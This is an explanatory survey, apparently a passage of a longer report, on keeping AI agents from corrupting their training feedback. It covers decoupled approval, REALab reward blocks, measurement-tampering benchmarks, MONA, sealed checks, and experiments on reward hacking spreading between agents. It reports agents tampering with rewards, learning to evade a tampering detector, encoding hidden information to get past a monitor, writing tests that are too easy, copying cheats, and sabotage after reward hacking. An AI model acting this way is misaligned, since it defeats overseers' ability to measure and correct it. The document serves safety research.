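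Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Whenever it tampers, it receives a rating of 10 at that step, whichever action the supervisor was rating. It currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action the agent takes | Rating received for work | Rating received for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 10 | 10 |
| Average over both | 5.5 | 5 |

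In ordinary training, the agent receives a rating for the action it took. Work gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so training favours tampering. With two independent draws, one for the action the agent takes and one for the action the supervisor rates, the supervisor sometimes rates work while the agent is tampering, so work gets some of the false 10s. Work averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5, while tampering averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. Training now favours work, even though the supervisor never noticed the tampering.

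However, the advantage is small. If the agent works on a fraction p of its steps, the average rating is 10 − 9p for work and 10 − 10p for tampering, so the gap is only p. An agent that tampers nine times in ten sees average ratings of 9.1 for work and 9.0 for tampering, and one that always tampers learns nothing. In the simplest version of the algorithm, training pushes the agent towards work in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap. At p = ½ this product is 0.125, compared with 0.25 if every rating were honest and −2.25 in ordinary training.

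Uesato and colleagues prove their main result for a milder kind of tampering, which adds a fixed amount to every rating instead of overwriting it. If tampering adds 10, work averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 11 = 6 and tampering averages 5. The gap is 1, the same as with uncorrupted ratings, however often the agent tampers. On average, then, each training update is the same as it would be without corruption.

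They concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If tampering raises only the ratings given to tampering, work always gets 1 and tampering averages 10 × (1 − p), so training favours tampering once the agent does it on more than a tenth of its steps. They suspect that the method would still work if such actions were rare enough at the start. This example supports that view, but they leave the proof to others. They also tested the method in a simulated world.

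A more basic limit is that a developer can't decouple real outcomes in this way, because an outcome exists only for the action taken. If the agent installs one repair in an online shop, the developer can judge it by next month's orders, but has no orders by which to judge a different repair. A supervisor can give an opinion of that repair, though Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder than rating what actually happened, because the supervisor has to imagine the consequences. Decoupled approval therefore removes one incentive to tamper by relying on supervisors' opinions, which outcome signals were meant to replace.

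Forecasts of events that the agent can't influence are an exception. Once the airport records a high temperature of 87°F, the developer can score any forecast of it, including one the agent considered but never announced.

### Keeping the agent's report out of its own score

A developer who has to score an agent by the outcome of the action taken can still stop the agent from raising its score through persuasion. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies a setting in which several paid advisers, who may be people or AI agents, advise a company on moving a production system to new software. The company reads all the advice and picks a plan, and later somebody decides whether it worked and pays the advisers. If a single language model call does all of this, a persuasive report can influence both the choice of plan and the verdict on it.

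Della Penna calls the remedy settlement factorization. An adviser's report may influence the decision as much as it deserves to, but once the decision is fixed, the report must not further influence the label, the verdict that determines that adviser's reward. The label can come from hidden tests, records of what the software did, later audits or the other advisers' reports. Making two separate calls to a model isn't enough if the evaluator still reads a summary the adviser wrote.

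In practice a little of the report may leak through. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities of the actual label and those of a clean reference procedure agreed beforehand. For a label that can only be "success" or "failure", ε = 0.05 means that the chance of "success" may be off by up to five percentage points. If payments vary over a range L, Della Penna proves that the leak reduces the advantage of honest advice by at most

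2Lε.

Suppose "success" pays $100 and "failure" pays nothing. The leak can then cause a loss of at most 2 × $100 × 0.05 = $10. The factor of 2 is needed because the label's chance of being "success" may be five percentage points too low after an honest report and five points too high after a misleading one. Della Penna constructs a case in which the loss is the full $10, so nobody can prove a smaller bound without further assumptions.

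If honest advice would earn $15 more than any misleading advice under a clean label, it still earns at least $5 more with the leak, which can reduce the advantage by at most $10. If the adviser also gains $6 from having its own plan chosen, the guarantee fails, because $6 + $10 is more than $15. Doubling the payments would restore the guarantee, because honest advice would then earn at least $30 − $20 = $10 more, and the adviser's outside interest would still be $6. With a leak of 0.08, however, the possible damage at the original payments would be $16, which exceeds the $15 advantage. Raising the payments would then increase the possible profit from deception just as fast as the reward for honesty, so the company would have to reduce the leak.

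The company can reduce the leak to (1 − a)ε by using the clean procedure to settle a randomly chosen share a of cases. In the example with the $6 interest, any share over 10% is enough. The adviser must not be able to predict or influence which cases the company picks, or it will deceive in the others.

A company could test for a leak by giving the evaluator the same case with a different report and seeing how often the verdict changes. Della Penna warns that such tests can't certify that a leak is small when labels can take many forms, and prefers to limit by design what the evaluator can learn from the report.

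The choice of label also matters when many advisers contribute to one decision. Suppose eleven advisers each have a clue that is right 70% of the time, and the company follows the majority. If their pay depends only on the joint decision and its outcome, honesty is worth at most about 10% of the payment range, because one adviser's report seldom changes the decision. If the company instead pays each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the other ten, honesty is worth about 32%. These figures assume that the others are honest and that their mistakes are independent.

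Factorization doesn't remove the adviser's influence over which outcome occurs. If the company always follows the advice, only the recommended plan has a result, so the label depends on the report. One known solution is to give every plan some chance of being chosen, but the company would then sometimes have to carry out a plan it believes is worse.

### What corruption costs and what it yields

Designers of prediction markets usually assume that somebody would like to corrupt a ruling, and try to make the cost of doing so, including the risk of punishment, higher than the gain.

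The trader with 10,000 contracts on a high of 88°F or more gains $10,000 if the report is wrong, since each contract then pays $1 instead of nothing. Suppose corrupting one sensor costs $6,000, all risks included. If the contract settles on a single sensor, he makes $4,000 by corrupting it. If it settles on the median of three, he has to corrupt two, which costs $12,000, more than he would gain. The median also protects against accidental failures. If each sensor independently fails on 2% of days, two or more fail together on about 0.12% of days.

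This protection disappears if the three sensors send their readings through one computer that is no harder to corrupt than a single sensor. It also disappears if the trader buys 20,000 contracts, because a false report is then worth $20,000. A market's operator can limit the bets placed there, but not bets made elsewhere on the same ruling. *Augur* (2015), which describes a market whose token holders decide outcomes, concedes that these outside bets are unknowable, so nobody can be certain the market is secure against a rational attacker.

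The prediction market Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone posts a bond and proposes an outcome. The outcome stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period, from two hours to two days. Token holders vote on disputes. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), UMA is meant to make buying enough tokens to control a vote cost more than anyone could gain from it.

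*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) sets out a version of this condition for a vote that half of the tokens can decide. If I is the amount at stake, p the price of a token and |T| the number of tokens, the vote is secure only if

I < ½ p|T|.

The tokens therefore have to be worth more than twice the amount at stake, I. Suppose their only income is a fee on each ruling, equal to a fraction x of I. With n rulings a year and investors who expect an annual yield of Y, the tokens are worth nxI/Y in total, so the condition becomes x > 2Y/n. With one ruling a month and a 30% yield, the fee has to exceed 5% of the amount at stake. With one ruling a week and a 25% yield, it has to exceed about 1%.

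The condition also assumes that the attacker starts with no tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that five digital wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. Holders who already have enough votes don't need to buy more, although they may lose money if the tokens then fall in value. Because the system rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, smaller holders may also vote with a large holder instead of according to the facts.

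Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, a proposal from their company Operator Labs, want to apply the same logic to work by AI agents. An agent posts a bond B before doing a task, and anyone can win the bond by proving that the result is wrong. If a challenge costs F and the chance of an error is P, challenging pays only when

B > F/P.

If a challenge costs $20 and one result in ten is wrong, the bond must be over $200. If the agents improve until only one result in a thousand is wrong, it must be over $20,000. Because good work removes the incentive to check it, Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers whether or not they find an error. They expect the scheme to get stronger as AI improves, since checking will become cheaper. But a more capable agent may also make errors that are harder to find, and they assume that at least one participant can always find and demonstrate an error at a finite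 cost. That assumption is in doubt for a long task that nobody has time to check.

All these inequalities do not apply well to an agent whose gain is reward. A trader who spends $12,000 to gain $10,000 loses money, but an agent that spends $12,000 of its developer's computing budget to raise its reward from 6 to 10 gains four points unless the developer subtracts the expense from the reward. A forfeited bond likewise doesn't reduce the agent's gain unless the developer subtracts it. Fines and prison deter a trader even if the market's designer does nothing, whereas an agent's developer has to build every deterrent into the reward. Training can also reinforce a method that raises reward by only a fraction of a point, while a trader may not bother to corrupt a sensor for five dollars. The inequalities are still useful for judging whether outsiders are likely to corrupt a source that an agent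 learns from.

### Six criteria and their prices

The models suggest six things to ask of an outcome signal, and every one of them costs something.

The agent shouldn't be able to write the signal. In an influence diagram, its actions should affect its reward only through the event itself, not by directly changing the measurement, the ruling or the delivery. This barely hinders an agent that forecasts airport temperatures. But an agent that repairs a shop may need to edit the order records that determine its score, and without access to them it may do the job badly or not at all. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

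The agent should also be unable to learn the signal in advance, such as the answers to a test or which pieces of work the developer will check. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find in an economic model that even rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't predict when an audit will come, and the penalties can be made large enough. The developer pays for the audits and for new tests when old ones become known. If a routine ruling costs $2 and a full check costs $50, fully checking a random 10% of cases instead brings the average cost to $6.80 per case. Secrecy also leaves an honest agent with less information about what the developer wants.

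The agent's report shouldn't be used to determine the label, as in Della Penna's model. An evaluator who counts the shop's missing orders shouldn't first read the agent's assurance that none are missing. But an evaluator who can't read the agent's account may take longer to assess a month of work and may misunderstand what the agent did.

Measurements should be independent of one another, because independence makes the majority vote in Everitt and colleagues' corrupted-reward model reliable. Three weather stations cost roughly three times as much as one, and the developer also has to check whether they share a power supply, a manufacturer or a data feed.

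Whoever corrupts the signal should lose more than they gain. For traders, this requires targets that are expensive to manipulate and limits on the stakes. These safeguards result in fees or smaller markets. For an agent, the developer has to build the losses from corruption into the reward, and can include only the ones that somebody notices.

Finally, people should be able to correct errors before the agent receives its reward. UMA's dispute period allows this, and the rocks-and-diamonds example shows that the agent must also have no reason to avoid the correction. Waiting for corrections delays feedback. A developer who waits for the National Weather Service's quality check before using a temperature as a label can train only on temperatures that are at least three months old. A long correction period also gives anyone who wants to corrupt the ruling more time to try.

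A signal could meet all six criteria and still reward outcome manipulation, such as delaying flights to make a forecast come true.

US derivatives law has a standard that also covers manipulation of whatever underlies a contract. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a registered exchange such as Kalshi may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the act, advises exchanges to consider whether the settlement figure is reliable, public and timely. If a private firm calculates the figure, exchanges should also check that the firm has safeguards, such as banning its employees from trading. These considerations are close to several of the six criteria, but "readily" makes the standard a matter of degree, and an exchange can usually certify its own contracts without waiting for approval.

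The law also relies on people's fear of penalties. It exists to protect traders and the market, and it doesn't require a settlement to be a good training label.

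## Controlled experiments with agents that can reach their feedback

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether an agent has corrupted its feedback, because the feedback may be the only record of what the agent did. In a controlled experiment, researchers can keep a second record that the agent can't alter and compare it with the score the agent received. They can then add or remove one safeguard at a time.

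### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Most simulated worlds deliver the reward through a channel that nothing inside the world can affect. In REALab (2020), Kumar and colleagues removed that channel and stored the reward in simulated objects that the agent can push, carry or throw. They usually used two blocks, a base and an offset, with the distance between them as the reward. A program acts as the supervisor and moves the offset block to show each new reward.

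Suppose the true reward is 3. If the agent shoves the offset block 50 units further away, it receives 53, but the program puts the block back at the next step. If the agent shoves the base block 50 units in the opposite direction, every later reward is 50 too high, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Both shoves tamper with the delivery of the reward, but the agent can't alter the true reward, which the simulator stores separately.

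Uesato and colleagues used this world to test decoupled approval, in which a supervisor rates one action while the agent carries out another. The agent had a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the run, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted a run as tampering if the reward shown by the blocks ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

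| What the agent learned from | Runs with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards read from the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent that received its rewards directly had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6% of runs. Agents trained with decoupled approval disturbed them at the same rate. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

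Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval rather than decoupling. An agent that learns only to earn a high rating for its next action has no reason to look for the blocks. Without decoupling, though, the agent gathered apples until it came across a block, threw the block to raise its rating, and went back to gathering apples. Decoupling made this behavior much rarer.

Uesato and colleagues trained the detector on labelled examples of tampering, and it then caught every tampering run by an agent it had not seen before. They next used it to penalise an agent during training and to stop any run that looked suspicious. This training favoured tampering that went unnoticed, and the agent eventually found a way of moving the blocks that the detector missed. It tampered undetected in 46% of its runs.

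The experiment suggests that a developer who can't meet the criterion that an agent shouldn't be able to write its own signal can still remove much of the incentive to tamper. But the approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so they reflected almost exactly how good each action was. An engineer rating one step of a month-long software repair would know much less about how good that step was. Each result is also an average of only two training runs.

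### Sensors that agree falsely

Several sensors protect a signal only if they don't fail together. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which sensors do fail together. No agent learned to tamper in this study. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the tampering into the examples themselves and tested whether a language model could be made to detect it.

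In each example of the simplest dataset, a protector and a robber act on a simulated vault containing a diamond. Three measurements report whether the contents shine like a diamond, are as hard as a diamond, and appear as a diamond in the vault's own description. The measurements are always correct in the easy examples, but in the hard ones all three may still report a diamond after it is gone. Of 20,000 hard training examples, all three measurements correctly reported a diamond in 40% and falsely reported one in 10%, so one in five unanimous reports of a diamond was wrong.

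The model could learn the truth from the easy examples, but for the hard ones it had only the measurements. Roger and colleagues scored each method by its chance of rating a randomly chosen true report above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. One baseline trained the model on the easy examples alone, and another trained it to predict the measurements.

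A better method used disagreements between sensors. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody may have tampered with two of them and failed with the third. A classifier that learns to recognise these partly successful attempts may also recognise fully successful ones.

Four methods beat the baselines on the diamond dataset. Roger and colleagues describe the gap between these methods and a model trained on the true answers as large in one passage and small in another, so its size is unclear. In another dataset of stories, an AI has to meet a profit target, and an auditor checks the result by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and going through the transactions. The method based on disagreements did best on that dataset but was far from perfect.

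The simple baselines did better than most of the new methods on the dataset closest to the problems developers already face, in which a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of predicting test results. They also note that this dataset has no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. A skilled agent might also leave little such evidence, so these methods could be weakest against the agents that developers worry about most.

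### Approval given before the outcome

A developer can also try to remove the reason for tampering, as decoupled approval does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method close to the one Byrnes discussed, in which an overseer scores each step in advance. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, action a in situation s gets credit only for

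r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can think as far ahead as it is able, but it can't base the estimate on what the action led to.

One of the three test environments for MONA is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. Its designers want it to push in only one box, and the run ends when the camera sees that box in the hole. If the agent blocks the camera's view first, the run continues and it can push in both. Even a detour of 30 steps would reduce its reward by only 0.3, while the second box adds 1. Ordinary training gives the detour credit for this later reward, whereas MONA gives it credit only if the overseer approves of blocking the camera.

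*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes its final rates from data that the original researchers released. After ordinary training, a neural network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. After training with MONA, it never did this and carried out the intended task 99.9% of the time.

The agents in the other two environments were language models. In one, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned points for passing them. A second model scored each test for correctness, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were too easy. Its measured score rose, while its score on the researchers' hidden tests stayed low. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but did better on the hidden tests.

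In the remaining environment, the agent removed the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training avoided mentioning it, but described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions followed the tone. The monitor may not have caused this, because in one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the agent still conveyed it only through tone. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

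In the variation of the loan experiment most relevant to outcome signals, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model completed the task, and the quality of its loan decision determined the approval the agent received. The agent soon learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, where the frozen copy could act on it. MONA's protection therefore depends on keeping real consequences out of training. It offers a way to do without outcome signals but doesn't make them safer to use.

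An agent trained with MONA also loses any foresight that its overseer lacks. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's surprising move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because no human overseer could have predicted how good it was. Silver and Sutton object to this limit. Farquhar and colleagues accept it only for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and recommend better monitoring for current systems instead. MONA also doesn't address cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that merely returns the answers its tests expect.

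The overseer doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the camera environment, they could still find a setting at which the agent did its task honestly, though the agent sometimes had to plan more than one step ahead. Heath made the overseer more realistic by replacing exact approval with models that had to learn what to approve. No agent went back to blocking the camera, but the best one did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so they may not have trained long enough to learn either the task or how to cheat.

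### Agents that rewrite their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests once, as in the MONA experiment, can make them too easy. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens when an agent keeps rewriting its tests. Their agents were language models trying to improve a program that plays an Atari game. The models themselves didn't change. In each of ten rounds, a model read the current program, its tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests.

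After the last round, Guo and colleagues measured how well the program actually played in 30 complete games, and showed the model neither the games nor the results. These games could differ slightly from the ones the model knew, for instance by sometimes repeating the program's previous move.

Seven models each worked on five games without any safeguard, producing 35 final programs. All 35 scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the tests their own models had written, but 15 played worse than a player who pressed buttons at random. For example, GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored 1.00 on its own tests and 0 in the hidden games.

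Some models never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run of the game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its score on the tests the model had written stayed near 1.00 throughout. This mismatch can arise without any intention to cheat, because a model that misunderstands how the ball moves can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

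Stricter rules for the model's tests didn't reliably help. One rule allowed only changes that made the tests more demanding, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of the six models in the main Breakout comparison ended with lower scores than with no rule.

### What an agent's own evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on any rule that accepts or rejects edits using only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the rule rejects a harmless edit, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Let D measure how well the visible evidence distinguishes the two kinds of edit. Formally, D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that any observable event can have between harmless and harmful edits. Then

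α + β ≥ 1 − D.

Harmless edits are accepted with probability 1 − α and harmful ones with probability β. Because acceptance is itself an observable event, the difference between these probabilities, 1 − α − β, can't be more than D.

Suppose an agent's tests pass 95% of harmless edits and 75% of harmful ones, and no other visible evidence separates them better. Then D is 0.2 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Accepting everything that passes would reject 5% of harmless edits (α = 0.05) and accept 75% of harmful ones (β = 0.75). A stricter rule would accept fewer harmful edits but reject more harmless ones, and the total would still be at least 0.8.

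Some self-testing can still be useful despite the limit. If D were 0.9, the errors could add up to as little as 0.1. An outside check is useful only if it raises D, and a hidden test that both kinds of edit pass equally often would add nothing.

### Adding a sealed check

The remedy that Guo and colleagues tested is a sealed check, one that the agent can't write or read and whose detailed results it never learns. They call their version SEAL. The model keeps its own tests for debugging. Before each edit takes effect, however, the system plays a separate set of hidden games with both the current program and the new one. Let b be the current program's average score and c the new program's. The system accepts the edit if

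c ≥ b − δ,

where δ is a small allowance for chance, either a fixed minimum or a fixed share of b, whichever is larger. If the edit fails, the system restores the old program together with its old tests. The model learns only whether the system accepted the edit.

For example, if b is 20 and the allowance is 10%, a new program must score at least 18. The rule compares each edit only with the version before it, so small losses could add up. Three edits that each lost the full 10% would lower the score from 20 to about 14.6.

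Guo and colleagues also ran a version in which the model received the hidden scores after a rejection. The Breakout results are averages of three runs, and the figure after each "±" is half the difference between the best and worst runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human player scores about 30.

| Model | No safeguard | Sealed check | Same check, scores leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
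| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

The sealed check raised the average score of every model. The evidence that it has to stay secret is weaker. Leaking the scores made no difference for DeepSeek and little for Gemini or MiniMax. The large drops were in Doubao's and GPT-5.5's scores, but Doubao's three runs with the sealed check differed by as much as 52 points. The leak lowers the average across all six models from 21.5 to 15.4, but only from 18.8 to 15.9 if Doubao is excluded. Secrecy probably helps some models, but three runs per model are too few to establish by how much.

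The sealed check helps in two ways, by supplying outside evidence and by restoring the old program after a bad edit. Guo and colleagues separated these effects in a smaller trial with four models, in which every method could try the same number of edits. The average final score was 7.7 with no safeguard, 13.9 with a system that restored the old version whenever the model's own tests rejected an edit, and 15.4 with the sealed check. In that trial, most of the gain came from restoring old versions, and the hidden games added 1.5 points. In the main comparison, however, the same self-test system scored less than half as much as the sealed check for four of the five models that finished in time.

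On three other games, the sealed check led to a better final score in nine of twelve comparisons and the same score in two. But in one run it accepted an edit that raised the score in its hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2, while the program's real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The check used too few games to rank the two programs correctly. It then rejected all 19 later edits, which prevented further losses but also left the program at 13.8.

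These experiments test whether it helps to prevent an agent from writing its feedback signal or learning it in advance, and whether it helps to undo mistakes. This is easier in an Atari game than it would usually be, because the game has an exact score and another hidden round takes little effort to run. An online shop owner who wanted a check that the agent could neither alter nor learn in advance would first need a reliable way to count lost orders.

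### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents often share their work, so a false "pass" for one may affect the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, writing down its design and predictions before running it. The agents used six commercial models, but 16,129 of them used the same one, gpt-5.6-luna.

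Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent therefore had to fail a test or report the problem. A cheating agent usually wrote a program that gave the wrong answer only where the faulty test expected it. That is reward gaming, but Vaid also counted agents that tampered with the test file.

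When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't read it.

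When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid put an identical cheat in the record but marked it "rejected", most agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. The two experiments differed in more than the label, so the lower figure doesn't prove that agents take a reviewer more seriously.

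Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, and some agents wrote this in their reasoning. But agents could also find in the record a method that worked when every honest program had failed, which would explain why cheats still spread when they were rejected.

Errors were easier to correct before acceptance than after it. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if the record marked the cheat as accepted. Adding a note about an audit that had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. This supports the criterion that people should be able to correct a ruling before it takes effect. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

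Models differed in how they responded to one accepted cheat in the record. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 86% cheated after seeing it, compared with 9% otherwise. The figures for gpt-5.6-terra were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the 70% rate fell to 39%.

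In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) found a much smaller effect in another preregistered experiment. They placed 1,260 agents from seven models in teams of three and gave each agent a different programming task with one contradictory test. A scripted teammate then said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. The share of agents that cheated was 66.2% after the confession, 55.7% after the honest message and 62.9% after silence.

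The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Ozer and colleagues had told their agents that three earlier attempts had failed and that the team leader had criticised them, so most cheated without any encouragement. Some models had already settled on whether to cheat, and the teammate's message affected only the others. Their agents also only read a teammate's claim in a chat, whereas Vaid's could open the cheating program itself and usually saw that the system had accepted it. Agents may therefore be much less likely to copy cheating they are told about than cheating they can see has succeeded.

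These percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Every problem in the main trials had a faulty test that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Training on checks that can be cheated

The models in the group experiments stayed the same whatever they did, but when a model cheats during training, the reward changes the model itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment on this effect in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to deceive people and attempt sabotage.

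Instructions that strictly forbade cheating made the wider misbehaviour more likely. One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating under such an instruction also learns to break rules, while a model permitted to exploit a test does not. The experiment examined what happens once training has rewarded such cheats, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would discover them unaided, because the researchers supplied the hints.

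Anthropic returned to the subject in 2026 with *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Another 2026 study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, examines how rewarding misbehaviour during training affects models that developers have already taught a particular character.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether a developer can prevent the wider damage by changing what a model believes about cheating. The researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, in an environment where it could cheat. To separate the effect of cheating from that of extra programming practice, they also trained models in the same environment with the weaknesses repaired. The documents did not prevent wider misbehaviour.

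A false reward may therefore do more than make one score wrong. Developers could discount noisy scores afterwards, but they have a much stronger reason to repair the check before training begins if the error also changes how the model behaves on other tasks.

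## Training studies that use real-world outcomes as reward

Researchers have mostly used forecasting to test whether real-world outcomes make good rewards. The controlled experiments instead show how a reward fails when an agent can tamper with it.

A forecasting agent can't look up the correct answer, because the answer doesn't exist yet when the agent replies. Once the event has happened, nobody has to judge the agent's work. If the agent gave a 70% chance of rain in Dallas, a program looks up whether it rained and computes the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, places forecasting in a grey zone between mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer at once, and tasks that have no such clean check.

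A single outcome is weak evidence of what the probability was. Rain in Dallas is consistent with both a 70% chance and a 20% chance. The developer therefore needs a scoring rule that gives the right probability the best score on average.

### The Brier score

The usual choice is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is

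(p − x)².

A perfect forecast gets a penalty of 0, the worst possible forecast gets 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In training, the reward is usually the negative of this penalty.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. To see why, let q be the true chance of the event. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

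q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast p and the outcome x, then for an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so training would teach the agent to exaggerate. Counting how often the agent picks the likelier side also fails, because forecasts of 51% and 99% then get the same reward.

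Researchers also report calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and average the gap between that probability and how often the events happened. A forecaster who gives the long-run average for every question can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, so calibration is only informative alongside the Brier score.

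### Learning from settled contracts

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 settled yes-or-no contracts from Polymarket. For each one, they picked a random date when the contract was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. In a second round, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

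They had to change the learning algorithm to make this work. The standard version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), draws several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, so every question has a similar influence on training.

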